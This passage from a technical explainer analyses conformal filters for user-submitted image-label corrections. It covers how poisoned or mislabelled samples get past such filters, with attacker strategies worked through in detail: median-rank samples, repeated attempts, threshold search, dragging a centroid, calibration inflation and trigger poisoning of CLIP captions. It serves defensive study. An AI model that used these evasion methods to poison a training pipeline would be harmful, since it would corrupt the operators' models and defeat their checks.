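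This way of setting β can let more corrections through than a fixed threshold would. Suppose the model misclassifies 10 of the 99 stockpots in the calibration set, and these have the 10 lowest probabilities for "stockpot". The threshold then falls in the middle of those 10 probabilities, so about half of the photos that users send to correct similar mistakes will pass. If the model rarely misclassifies a class, the threshold will usually be higher and most corrections will fail.

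A distance score can also take the label into account. Gammerman and Vovk add up the distances from an example to its k nearest neighbours with the same label, then divide by the same sum for its k nearest neighbours with other labels. A photo surrounded by examples of its own class gets a low score. On a set of scanned postal digits, a classifier that used only the nearest neighbour had an error rate of 2.2%, and the conformal version ruled out every label but one at the 1% level for more than 95% of the test images.

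A filter could instead use the plain distance to the nearest example with the submitted label. Some made-up distances illustrate how these scores differ. The typical mug is 1 unit from the nearest trusted mug and 4 from the nearest bowl, and the noise image is far from both.

| Photo and submitted label | 1 − label probability | Distance ratio | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mug, "mug" | 0.02 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 |
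| Typical mug, "bowl" | 0.98 | 4/1 = 4 | 4 |
| Noise image, "mug" | 0.01 | 50/52 ≈ 0.96 | 50 |

The probability score is lowest for the noise image, because the model is confident that it shows a mug. The image's ratio is only moderately high, because an image far from everything is about equally far from each class. If more than 5% of honest mugs have a ratio above 0.96, the noise image will pass. The plain distance makes the noise image stand out clearly, but it catches the mislabelled mug only if honest bowls are rarely 4 units from their nearest neighbour. The ratio separates that mug well from ordinary samples.

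A third kind of score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. After training on familiar images, it should rebuild similar ones accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can measure strangeness. Cai and colleagues also gave the model's predicted class to the decoder, the part that rebuilds the image. For each test image, they generated several reconstructions and averaged their errors.

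The method was almost perfect at detecting images with a different appearance. After training on black-and-white handwritten digits, it detected digits on coloured backgrounds and photos of house numbers, each with an AUROC of at least 0.998. It was worse at detecting new classes. Cai and colleagues trained it on six of a dataset's ten classes and tested whether it could detect the other four. The AUROC was 0.94 for handwritten digits, 0.84 for house numbers and 0.69 for CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that other methods of the time did better on new classes and say they used a small network to keep detection fast.

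The CIFAR-10 result is probably the most relevant to household objects, because CIFAR-10 also contains photos of varied objects. On those photos, the score often ranked familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones.

This score cannot check labels as it stands, because the decoder receives the model's prediction, not the user's label. A filter could give the decoder the submitted label instead. If a mug arrived labelled "bowl", the decoder would then reconstruct it as a bowl, which might produce a large error. Cai and colleagues did not test this.

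### Testing the input alone or within its label

The choice of score is closely tied to the choice of calibration examples. An input-only test, the kind Bates and colleagues study, scores each photo without using its label and compares that score with the scores of all the calibration photos. It can detect a strange photo but not a wrong label, because changing the label doesn't change the p-value.

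A within-label test uses a score that depends on both the photo and the label, and compares it only with the scores of calibration photos that have the same label. Suppose a photo of a mug is labelled "bowl". If the model gives "bowl" a lower probability for this photo than for any of 99 trusted photos of bowls, then p = 0.01 and the filter refuses the sample.

A filter can also use a label-dependent score but compare it with the whole calibration set. The false-rejection bound then holds for honest samples overall, but not necessarily for each class. If stockpots make up 8% of honest photos, the filter could refuse 40% of them and 2% of the other honest photos, and still refuse only about 5% overall. The within-label test prevents this because the proof applies separately to each class, as long as that class's honest photos are exchangeable with one another. The bound for each class also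 still holds if users start sending more stockpots and fewer mugs.

A within-label test catches a strange photo only if its score reflects how strange the photo is. With the probability score, a noise image labelled "mug" passes the test if the model confidently classifies it as a mug. An operator could therefore run two tests, such as an input-only test based on distance and a within-label test based on probability, and refuse any sample that fails either one. If each test uses α = 0.025, together they refuse at most 5% of familiar samples, because the chance of failing at least one test is no greater than the sum of the chances of failing each. The smaller α raises the minimum number of calibration photos from 19 to 39 per class.

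### Labels that the filter has never seen

The two tests treat a new class in opposite ways. When the first air fryer arrives, the calibration set contains no air fryers. The within-label formula therefore has n = 0 and gives

p = (1 + 0)/(0 + 1) = 1

so the filter accepts the photo at any α below 1. It would also accept a shoe, a blank wall or a noise image, as long as the label was new. The formula has nothing to compare the photo with, and its bound on false rejections holds trivially because it never refuses anything. The same thing keeps happening until the class has 19 trusted calibration photos.

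The input-only test can compare the photo with the calibration set. If its score works well, the air fryer looks stranger than most of the household objects in that set, and the filter refuses it. The false-rejection bound doesn't cover this refusal, because the photo isn't exchangeable with the calibration photos.

Like a fixed β, the probability score with the whole calibration set would usually block the air fryer if the filter counts the new label's missing probability as zero.

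| Sample | Input-only test with distance | Within-label test with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Typical mug labelled "bowl" | Accepts | Refuses |
| Noise image with the model's preferred label | Refuses | Accepts |
| First air fryer labelled "air fryer" | Tends to refuse | Accepts |
| Typical mug with an invented label | Accepts | Accepts |

Requiring a sample to pass both tests would stop the first two samples in the table, but it would also tend to stop the air fryer. The mug with an invented label would still pass, since the photo is ordinary and the label has no earlier samples to compare it with. An attacker could use this to create a false class among the mugs. Having a person approve each new label could prevent this.

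### Ambiguous samples and novel ones

A filter needs only the p-value of the submitted label, but computing one for every known label helps explain a refusal. Gammerman and Vovk summarise these p-values as credibility, which is the largest p-value, and confidence, which is one minus the second-largest. Low credibility means the photo doesn't fit any known label well. High confidence means every label except the best one fits badly.

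Confidence in this sense is different from the softmax confidence of a classifier, because a photo can have high confidence and low credibility at the same time. Here are some made-up p-values for a classifier that knows only mugs and bowls:

| Photo | p for "mug" | p for "bowl" | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mug | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Mug beside a bowl | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
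| Air fryer | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The confidence is as high for the air fryer as for the typical mug, but only because "bowl" fits the air fryer badly. "Mug" fits it almost as badly, which is why the credibility is low.

Gammerman and Vovk describe a classifier that labelled a badly written 6 from the postal digits as a 4, with 98.93% confidence. The prediction's credibility was only 1.43%, so at α = 0.05 the method would have ruled out all ten digits, including 4. Gammerman and Vovk suggest trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is at least about 5%.

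The labels with p-values above α form the prediction set. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of this set to distinguish two reasons why a classifier with two classes might decline to answer. It is an ambiguity rejection if the set contains both labels, because the classifier can't tell them apart, and a novelty rejection if the set is empty, because neither label fits. At α = 0.05, the mug beside a bowl is rejected as ambiguous and the air fryer as novel.

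A classifier has good reason to decline in both cases, but a filter for teaching samples has no good reason to refuse an ambiguous photo, because the user supplies the information that the model lacks. If someone labels the photo of a mug beside a bowl as "mug", the p-value of 0.12 is above α and the sample passes. Refusing such samples would discard some of the most useful lessons. However, the label "bowl" would also pass, so an attacker can choose either label for a sample near the boundary between two classes.

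An experiment by Dietterich shows how much this distinction can matter. A model classified handwritten digits, and the conformal version declined to answer whenever the prediction set didn't contain exactly one label. It declined 72% of the time, while a simple confidence threshold declined 33.4%. Dietterich concluded that conformal prediction had not worked well for rejection, but called for more experiments. The comparison was uneven, because the conformal version had a target error of 0.1% and the simple threshold 5%.

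The conformal version refused almost entirely because of ambiguity, since almost none of its prediction sets were empty. The sets contained the true label 99.97% of the time. A filter that accepted teaching samples whenever their label was in the set would have refused only 0.03% of correctly labelled samples, but it would have accepted many wrong labels because most sets contained several digits.

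When the filter refuses a teaching sample, the p-values for the other labels suggest why. If the submitted label has a low p-value and another label has a high one, the submitted label may be wrong. A legitimate correction produces the same pattern, though, because the user submits a label that the model considers unlikely. If every known label has a low p-value, the photo is unfamiliar, but the p-values alone can't show whether it is legitimately new or poisoned.

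## What the conformal guarantee says about poisoned samples

The false-rejection bound holds only for samples exchangeable with the calibration set. A poisoned photo may not be exchangeable, because the attacker chooses what it looks like and can influence its rank. The proof therefore sets no limit on the share of poisoned samples the filter accepts.

Suppose an attacker sends a photo whose score equals the median of 99 calibration scores. Fifty of those scores are at least as high, so p = (1 + 50)/100 = 0.51 and the photo passes at any usual α. An attacker who can do this every time gets every photo accepted, while honest users may have one in twenty rejected at α = 0.05.

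The filter can slightly raise the poisoned share of the training data if the poisoned samples pass the test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples are poisoned, and the filter refuses 45 of the 900 honest ones but none of the poisoned ones. It then accepts 955 samples, of which 10.5% are poisoned. Passing the test at α = 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that a sample has a 95% chance of being honest.

A long run of p-values near 0.5 might look suspicious, since an honest user's p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The attacker can avoid this by aiming for a random rank with each sample. The p-values then look like those of an honest user, and the attacker loses only the same 5% of samples.

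### What an ordinary-looking sample can still do

A within-label test does still restrict the attacker, because a sample has to look ordinary for its label.

In the earlier example of class means, nine mugs averaged 2, the bowls averaged 8, and one photo at 12 labelled "mug" moved the dividing line from 5 to 5.5. Suppose a filter scores each photo by its distance from the trusted mug average of 2, and the fifth-farthest of 99 trusted mugs is 2 units away. The filter rejects the photo at 12 but accepts a photo at 4, which has p = 0.06.

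The attacker needs nine photos at 4 to raise the mug average to (9 × 2 + 9 × 4)/18 = 3 and move the line to 5.5. If the filter stays frozen, adding more of these photos cannot raise the average above 4 or move the line past 6. This limit comes from the shape of the accepted region, so another score with the same α could allow much more damage.

The attacker can also change anything the score ignores. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The detector multiplies a sample's features by its label, projects the result onto a fixed direction and checks whether the projected values follow the clean data's distribution.

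The attacker, who knows the direction onto which the detector projects samples, flips each poisoned sample's label and shifts its features so that its projected value is reflected about the clean average. Clean values are symmetric about that average, so the distribution of projected values stays the same. With half of 150 samples poisoned, the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24 and did not detect the attack, even though the attack changed the classifier's boundary. This detector tests a whole dataset, but a conformal filter that used the same projection as its score would have the same weakness.

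### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can't control the score precisely can keep trying. If each attempt passes independently with probability q, at least one of m attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |

Attempts are rarely independent in practice. An unsmoothed filter that isn't updated between attempts gives identical copies the same decision, so after a refusal the attacker has to vary the angle, lighting or crop. The filter may reject some photos however much the attacker varies them.

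This also means an accepted photo can be reused. At q = 5%, getting nine separate photos accepted takes 180 attempts on average. If the attacker instead sends eight more copies of the first photo that passes, the expected total is 28.

The search is even faster if the attacker can tell which samples the filter accepts. For example, the attacker could blend a bowl photo gradually into a mug photo and label every version "bowl". If the score rises steadily from bowl to mug, testing the midpoint each time halves the range that contains the threshold, so ten tests locate it to within a thousandth of the original range.

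The operator can limit the number of attempts per account, although an attacker may open more accounts. The conformal guarantee doesn't help choose the limit, because α gives no information about q.

### Why a general bound on poison is out of reach

Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector can work against every attack, even if the detector is given the exact clean distribution P₀ and all N training samples. The result holds even when the attacker's distribution P_b must differ strongly from P₀, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same sample.

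If β is above 0 and infinitely many different samples are possible, every detector does no better than chance on some pair of P₀ and P_b. Digital images are finite in number, but for MNIST digits with β = 0.001, an error rate of 10% would still require at least 10^942 training samples. Pichler and colleagues extended the result to detectors that judge a single sample, as a filter does.

This is a worst-case result, and the worst pair of distributions may not resemble household photos at all. Detectors can still succeed against particular attacks. For instance, when both P₀ and P_b are known, classical statistics gives the best possible test and its exact error rate. A useful bound on missed poison therefore has to assume something about the attack.

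Concept drift creates a separate problem. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that never learn which inputs were honest. If such a detector must refuse at most a share α of honest inputs even after drift, there are cases in which it can catch no more than this share of the unwanted ones:

α/(π + α(1 − π))

Here π is the unwanted share of the stream. To see where the formula comes from, suppose 100 of 1,000 photos are poisoned and look exactly like the strangest 5% of honest photos. About 45 of the 900 honest photos fall in that 5%, so 145 photos look strange.

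The same 1,000 photos could have come entirely from honest users whose photos had drifted. In that case, a filter with α = 0.05 can refuse at most 50 on average. The photos are the same in both cases, so this limit also applies when 145 of them are poisoned, and the filter catches at most 50/145 ≈ 34% of the poison on average. An operator could refuse all 145, but would then lose the false-rejection bound for honest photos that have drifted.

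### Calibrating on poisoned examples

Conformal prediction can bound missed poison if the calibration examples are themselves poisoned. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, used this idea in CASCADE, a method for cleaning the training data of models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions. The attacker adds a hidden trigger to some images and replaces their captions with ones about a target object, such as a banana. CASCADE then works as follows:

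1. For each image, an existing captioning model produces the text features of a suitable caption. CASCADE compares how well these and the actual caption match the image. A large gap suggests poisoning.
2. It accepts pairs whose gaps clearly belong to the lowest group and puts the 100 pairs with the largest gaps in a reference set of suspected poison.
3. It scores each remaining pair by how much its caption differs from the reference captions, using one minus their average cosine similarity.
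4. It computes a conformal p-value from the reference scores, accepts the pair if p ≤ ε and treats it as poisoned otherwise.

A low p-value now means that a pair looks unlike the known poison, so the test accepts pairs with low p-values instead of rejecting them. The usual ranking proof shows that the conformal test accepts at most a share ε of poisoned pairs, provided that they are exchangeable with the reference pairs. The proof doesn't cover pairs accepted in step 2, because this test isn't applied to them.

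Chen and colleagues tested nine attacks on CC3M, a collection of about 3.3 million captioned web images, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. The average AUROC was 0.987. Catching every poisoned pair meant discarding 5.8% of the clean ones on average, or about 190,000 pairs. Training on only the accepted pairs reduced the attacks' average success rate from 80% to 0.1%. Accuracy on ImageNet was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% after training on clean data.

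The proof needs a reference set that contains only poisoned pairs. In reference sets of 100 pairs, between 92% and 98% were poisoned, depending on the attack. Even a pure set might not be exchangeable with the remaining poison, because CASCADE picks the most mismatched pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat exchangeability as an idealisation.

A few honest pairs in the reference set can make the filter too strict. Suppose eight of the 100 are honest and every honest pair scores higher than every poisoned one. At ε = 0.05, the filter accepts a pair only if at most four reference scores are at least as high. A typical honest pair is equally likely to have any number of the eight honest references above it, from zero to eight, so the filter rejects it with probability 4/9. Setting ε = 0.1 would avoid these rejections, but it would double the share of poisoned pairs that the filter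 is allowed to miss.

Chen and colleagues found that CASCADE still ranked pairs fairly well with much worse reference sets. Its AUROC stayed above 0.87 even when only 80% of a 50-pair set was honest. But AUROC only measures ranking, so this doesn't show that the bound at a particular ε still held.

The reference examples also have to come from the same kind of attack. If they are all about bananas, a poisoned caption about kettles differs from them, gets a low p-value and passes. Varied captions can weaken the method even within one attack. When Chen and colleagues replaced the template captions with independent descriptions of the target and designed the trigger to evade the first step, the AUROC fell to 0.939.

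An online filter would need poisoned examples before it could start. With none, it would refuse every sample, because each would have p = 1. At ε = 0.05, it couldn't accept any sample until it had the usual minimum of 19 poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues say that CASCADE doesn't directly extend to continual learning, where new data keep arriving, and can't counter attacks that adjust the poison during training.

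Reversing the test also removes the bound on false rejections. A clean photo of a banana with an ordinary caption may look much like the poison, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often the filter discards such photos.

### The Conformal Separability Test

Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) claim in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that any effective poisoning of a dataset is detectable. They study trigger attacks, in which the attacker turns a clean dataset D into a poisoned dataset P by replacing some examples (x, y) with altered examples (t_x, t_y), such as a photo with a small magenta square and the label "airliner".

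The Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on D with one trained on P. Given an input, it takes the smaller of the two models' p-values for each label, then finds the largest of these across all labels. If that value is at most ε, the models' prediction sets have no label in common, and the test flags the input.

Here are some made-up p-values for a bowl with a sticker on it, after an attack that teaches the model to call such objects mugs:

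| Label | Model trained on D | Model trained on P | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bowl" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "Mug" | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The larger of the two minimums is 0.02, so the test flags the photo at ε = 0.05.

An attack is empirically (1 − r)-effective at (x, y) if it meets two conditions:

- With D, the p-value of the attacker's label t_y for the altered input t_x is below both r and the p-value of the original label y.
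- With P, the p-value of t_y is above r, and no other label's p-value exceeds r.

The sticker attack meets both conditions at r = 0.05. At level r, the prediction set from P contains only t_y and the set from D excludes it, so the two sets cannot overlap. Detection therefore follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack.

The theorem applies this to whole datasets. Two datasets are (ε, γ, δ)-separable if the chance that an example falls in both of their prediction sets, built at levels ε and γ, is below δ. For independent, exchangeable data, that chance is at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ). According to the theorem, D and P are (ε, ε, (1 − ε)²)-separable if D is exchangeable and P is effectively poisoned relative to D.

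Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that when the data are independent and exchangeable, the test flags an input with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% at ε = 0.05. This bound limits false alarms, but they compare it with their rate of missed poison.

The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy, because the lemma adds the same test example to both datasets. A simpler argument works without independence. Each prediction set misses the true label with probability at most ε, so the chance that at least one of the two misses it is at most 2ε, or 10% here.

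In the main experiments, Esfandiari and colleagues added small patches to CIFAR-10 photos and to GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images. They trained models on the clean and poisoned versions, then tested 500 clean and 500 triggered images that neither model had seen. These are the results at ε = 0.05:

| Dataset and share poisoned | Attack success | Triggered images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
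| CIFAR-10, 0% | 10.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB, 0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB, 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB, 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test worked well when the attack was strong. But with 0.01% of GTSRB poisoned, the attack succeeded 88% of the time and the test missed more than a quarter of the triggered images. An attack can therefore succeed in the ordinary sense without being "effective" as the theorem defines it.

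Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that makes small changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies a different, unaltered image. It succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. At a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of cases and raised false alarms in 3%.

The theorem doesn't cover a decision about one newly arrived teaching sample. The test can check a single input, but it needs a model that has already learned from the poison. A filter checking the first poisoned sample has no such model, so it would be comparing two clean models, as in the 0% rows, where the test misses nearly all the triggered images. The framework also doesn't cover attacks that add examples, and users of the household classifier can only add examples.

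An operator could instead train a trial copy of the model on recent samples and compare it with the trusted model. This might catch the sticker attack, but it would also flag successful honest corrections, because the test detects changed answers and honest teaching is also meant to change them. If users teach the copy that a stockpot isn't a saucepan, the trusted model's prediction set for a stockpot may contain only "saucepan" while the copy's contains only "stockpot".

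### Bounding both errors when labels are truthful

Both kinds of error can be bounded if the attacker can't lie about labels. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a setting in which honest inputs come from a fixed distribution and an attacker may insert any number of others. The learner predicts a label for each input or abstains, and then sees the true label. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) contrasts this with offline versions of the problem, where the learner starts with clean training data and can examine a large test set all at once. In the online setting, earlier data may include the attacker's inputs, and the learner must judge one sample at a time.

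*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) counts mistakes on all inputs but abstentions only on honest ones. If the learner knows the distribution of honest inputs, one of its algorithms makes at most d × ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes in T rounds and abstains on at most two honest inputs on average. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible combination.

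A classifier that finds a single cutoff on a line has d = 1, and over T = 10,000 rounds it makes at most 32 mistakes, however many inputs the attacker inserts. If the learner doesn't know the honest distribution and the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues' method can keep both errors to the order of √(dT), or roughly 100 each here, ignoring constants. They also prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off in general.

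These results assume that some available classifier labels every input correctly. They also concern when to make a prediction, whereas a filter controls when to learn. The household classifier would come closest to this setting if trusted staff labelled every photo, but the bounds wouldn't apply if users submitted false labels.

| Design | Error it bounds | Main assumption | What the bound leaves out |
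|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal filter | Refusing familiar honest samples | They are exchangeable with the calibration set | Accepting poison; refusing legitimate novelty |
| CASCADE's conformal test | Accepting poisoned pairs | They are exchangeable with known poisoned pairs | Refusing honest pairs; other kinds of attack |
| Conformal Separability Test | False alarms, and misses where the attack is effective by definition | Models trained on clean and poisoned versions of a dataset | Samples the model has not yet learned from; attacks that add examples |
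| Abstaining learner of Blanchard and colleagues | Mistakes on all inputs and abstentions on honest ones | Every label is true and honest inputs come from one distribution | False labels |

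## When the filter learns from the samples it accepts

A filter with a fixed trusted set gradually becomes outdated as household objects and cameras change, so the operator may add each accepted photo to the set. An attacker can then try to change what the filter accepts as well as the classifier, because the filter uses every wrongly accepted photo to judge later ones.

### What an accepted sample changes

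In the earlier example with nine mugs averaging 2, a frozen filter kept the learner's mug average from rising above 4. Suppose the filter instead accepts any photo within 2 units of the learner's current average. A first photo at 4 raises the average to 2.2, so the next can be at 4.2. After 17 photos, each placed at the limit, the average is 4.05, above the old ceiling. After 61, it is just above 6, and the filter accepts a typical bowl, at 8, labelled "mug".

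A score based on the nearest stored example fails much faster, because it doesn't average the new photo with the old ones. Say a typical mug is 4 units from the nearest trusted bowl, and the filter accepts distances up to 2. The attacker first sends an image halfway between the two, labelled "bowl". Once the filter has stored that image, the mug is 2 units from a stored example labelled "bowl", so the filter accepts it with that label too.

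Adding accepted samples to the calibration set has the opposite effect, as long as the scoring function stays fixed. With 99 calibration photos and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-highest calibration score. An accepted photo scores no higher than that, so adding it can't raise the threshold. As the set grows, the threshold moves down the ranking, to the sixth-highest score at 119 photos and the seventh-highest at 139.

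The filter therefore becomes stricter even if every user is honest. Each accepted photo comes from a population that has already lost its strangest members, and the filter then cuts 5% off what remains. When the set has grown by a factor g, the false-rejection rate is roughly

1 − (1 − α) × g^(−α/(1 − α))

At α = 0.05 this gives about 16% after tenfold growth and 25% after hundredfold growth.

An attacker can speed this up with harmless-looking photos. If someone sends 1,000 very ordinary, correctly labelled mug photos, the filter accepts them all and the calibration set for mugs grows from 99 to 1,099. The threshold is now the 55th-highest score. Since the new photos all score low, this is also the 55th-highest of the original 99 scores, so the filter refuses about 55% of honest mugs.

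### How far accepted samples can drag a centre

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how quickly an attacker can move a filter that learns from the samples it accepts. The filter is a detector that looks for hacking attempts in network traffic. It stores a centre, the mean of past requests, and accepts a new request if it lies within a radius r of that centre. Each accepted request updates the centre. The detector has no labels, but a class mean with a fixed acceptance radius works the same way.

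The attacker knows the detector's current state and can add requests but can't alter old ones. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request, the target, which currently lies outside the radius r. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best strategy is to place every sample on the boundary, in the direction of the target. They measure progress by the relative displacement D, which is the distance the centre has moved towards the target divided by r.

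If the detector starts with n samples and keeps everything, the k-th attack sample has a weight of 1/(n + k). It lies a distance r from the centre, so it moves the centre by r/(n + k). After i attack samples,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Reaching a displacement D therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) samples. This exponential growth makes the detector hard to poison, but it also means the detector hardly adapts to legitimate changes in the data.

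A detector that must adapt drops old data and keeps a fixed window of n samples. The simplest version removes one average sample each time it adds a new one, which gives the update c ← c + (x − c)/n. This is the earlier fixed-rate update for a class mean, with η = 1/n. Every boundary sample now moves the centre by r/n, so D = i/n after i such samples.

| Displacement of the centre | Attack samples if all data stay (n = 1,000) | Attack samples with a window of 1,000 |
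|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |

Changing which sample the window drops doesn't help much. Dropping a random one moves the centre just as far on average. Dropping the one nearest to the new sample preserves variety, but in Kloft and Laskov's simulations the centre still moved at a constant rate, and in high dimensions it moved faster than under the simplest rule. They also attacked this version with real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The window started with 250 honest requests, and the attacker needed to overwrite at most 35% of that number before the detector accepted the exploit.

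### Limits on the attacker's share

These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Honest samples pull the centre back, and this changes the result completely. Let ν be the attacker's share of the samples, and suppose honest samples average at the original centre. When the centre has moved by D radii, an attack sample pushes it a further 1/n, while an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

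ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 10% of the samples can move the centre by at most 0.11 radii on average, even with unlimited time. With half the samples, the limit is one radius. A larger window doesn't change the limit, but the centre takes longer to approach it. With n = 1,000 and ν = 10%, the centre covers about 60% of the distance to the limit in the first 1,000 samples.

For the household classifier, ν is the attacker's share of the photos with a particular label, which can be far higher than their share of all photos. Suppose honest users send 1,000 photos a week, of which five show stockpots. An attacker who adds ten photos labelled "stockpot" that week supplies 1% of all photos but two-thirds of those with that label, so the limit becomes two radii.

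The calculation also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest sample. As the centre moves, some honest samples on the far side fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false-rejection rate exceeds a cap φ, the detector restores a safe earlier state and stops learning. The bound on the expected displacement becomes

(ν + φ(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − φ))

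Up to a share φ of the honest samples can be missing, which multiplies their pull by 1 − φ. The missing samples lie mostly on the side away from the target, so the remaining ones can be skewed towards it. This skew adds the φ(1 − ν) term in the numerator. With ν = 10%, the bound is 0.117 radii at φ = 0.5% and 0.39 at φ = 20%.

In the web-traffic data, the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so small displacements were enough. The formula predicts that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack for the exploit with the 15.2% prediction, and it succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

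This is good evidence for the formula, but the setting was favourable. The theorem assumes that the detector rejects no honest requests, and this one initially rejected only 0.1% of them. A conformal filter with α = 0.05 rejects about 5% of honest samples from the start, so it is much further from meeting that assumption. The bound also limits only how far the centre moves, so it does not cover poisoned samples that already lie inside the radius, which the filter accepts without any displacement.

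### Impurity as an urn process

Balachandran studied feedback in detectors that update themselves without labels. The work is a single-author preprint from July 2026 and does not appear to have been peer reviewed. Balachandran mainly examined a detector that adds a fixed share of the strangest-looking points from each batch to a list of outliers, then treats later points as suspicious if they resemble those on the list.

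When a batch contains no outliers, the detector still has to add its quota to the list, so it adds some ordinary points. Other ordinary points that resemble them then look suspicious, and the detector adds more of those. This resembles a Pólya urn, a standard probability model in which one draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour, making that colour more likely to be drawn again.

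Let the impurity ρ be the share of the list that consists of ordinary points. The admission kernel q(ρ) is the expected share of ordinary points among the next additions. If the list holds n points after adding m new ones, its impurity changes on average by

(m/n) × (q(ρ) − ρ)

so it rises when the new additions are less pure than the list and falls when they are purer. Balachandran found that the kernel was close to a straight line, q(ρ) = a + bρ. Here a is the error rate with a perfectly clean list, and b measures how strongly past mistakes cause new ones. The impurity stops changing when a + bρ = ρ, which gives

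ρ = a/(1 − b)

For example, with a = 0.05 and b = 0, the list settles at 5% impurity. With the same a and b = 0.9, it settles at 50%, because the feedback multiplies the original error rate by ten. If a/(1 − b) is 1 or more, or if b reaches 1, the list eventually consists entirely of mistakes.

Balachandran fitted this line in 96 settings covering images, text and documents, and found slopes b between 0.93 and 0.96. The pooled values a = 0.048 and b = 0.947 imply an equilibrium of about 0.91, which the preprint rounds to 1. The measured impurity was above 0.9 when outliers were rare and arrived in bursts. In those streams, updating the detector lowered its AUROC by an average of 0.163.

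The slopes make feedback look like the main cause, but they come from pooling streams with very different shares of real outliers. The separate fits give another picture. The last column here follows from the rounded values of a and b:

| Real outliers in the stream | a | b | Equilibrium impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
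| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

At 1%, the list fills with ordinary points almost regardless of what is already on it, because the detector has to add a fixed quota from every batch and most batches contain only ordinary points. Feedback matters much more at 10% and 50%. Balachandran therefore attributes the narrow range of pooled slopes to the fixed quota, not to any general law about neural networks.

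A filter for teaching samples does not have to fill a quota, and it admits ordinary-looking samples instead of strange ones. The preprint also tested a detector closer to this, which keeps a bank of familiar points and adds the most ordinary-looking part of each batch. It errs when it adds outliers to the bank. With 1% outliers, the bank's impurity stayed near zero. At 5%, 10% and 50%, the slopes were 0.04, 0.56 and 0.96, so feedback became strong only when outliers were common. The average loss in AUROC was also much smaller, at 0.026. However, an attacker would design samples to look familiar, and these outliers were not designed that way.

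### Judging admissions against a frozen set

To stop the feedback, Balachandran proposes WARDEN, a detector that updates its list of outliers but never uses the list when deciding what to add. It uses a frozen scoring model to compare each candidate with a frozen reserve of ordinary points.

WARDEN first computes a conformal p-value against the reserve and converts it into an e-value. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 for an ordinary point, so an ordinary point has at most a 10% chance of an e-value of 10 or more. The conversion in the main experiments was

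e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9)

A p-value of 0.5 gives an e-value of about 0.19, and a p-value of 0.006 gives about 10. WARDEN then sorts the K e-values in a batch from largest to smallest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(δk), and adds the points with the k largest e-values to the list. The parameter δ limits the expected share of ordinary points among those added from each batch.

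With K = 64 and δ = 0.1, WARDEN can add a single point only if its e-value is at least 640, and ten points only if each has an e-value of at least 64. It can't add any point with an e-value below 10. Because the reserve holds 1,500 points, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,501, which gives an e-value of 72, so WARDEN adds either at least nine points from a batch or none.

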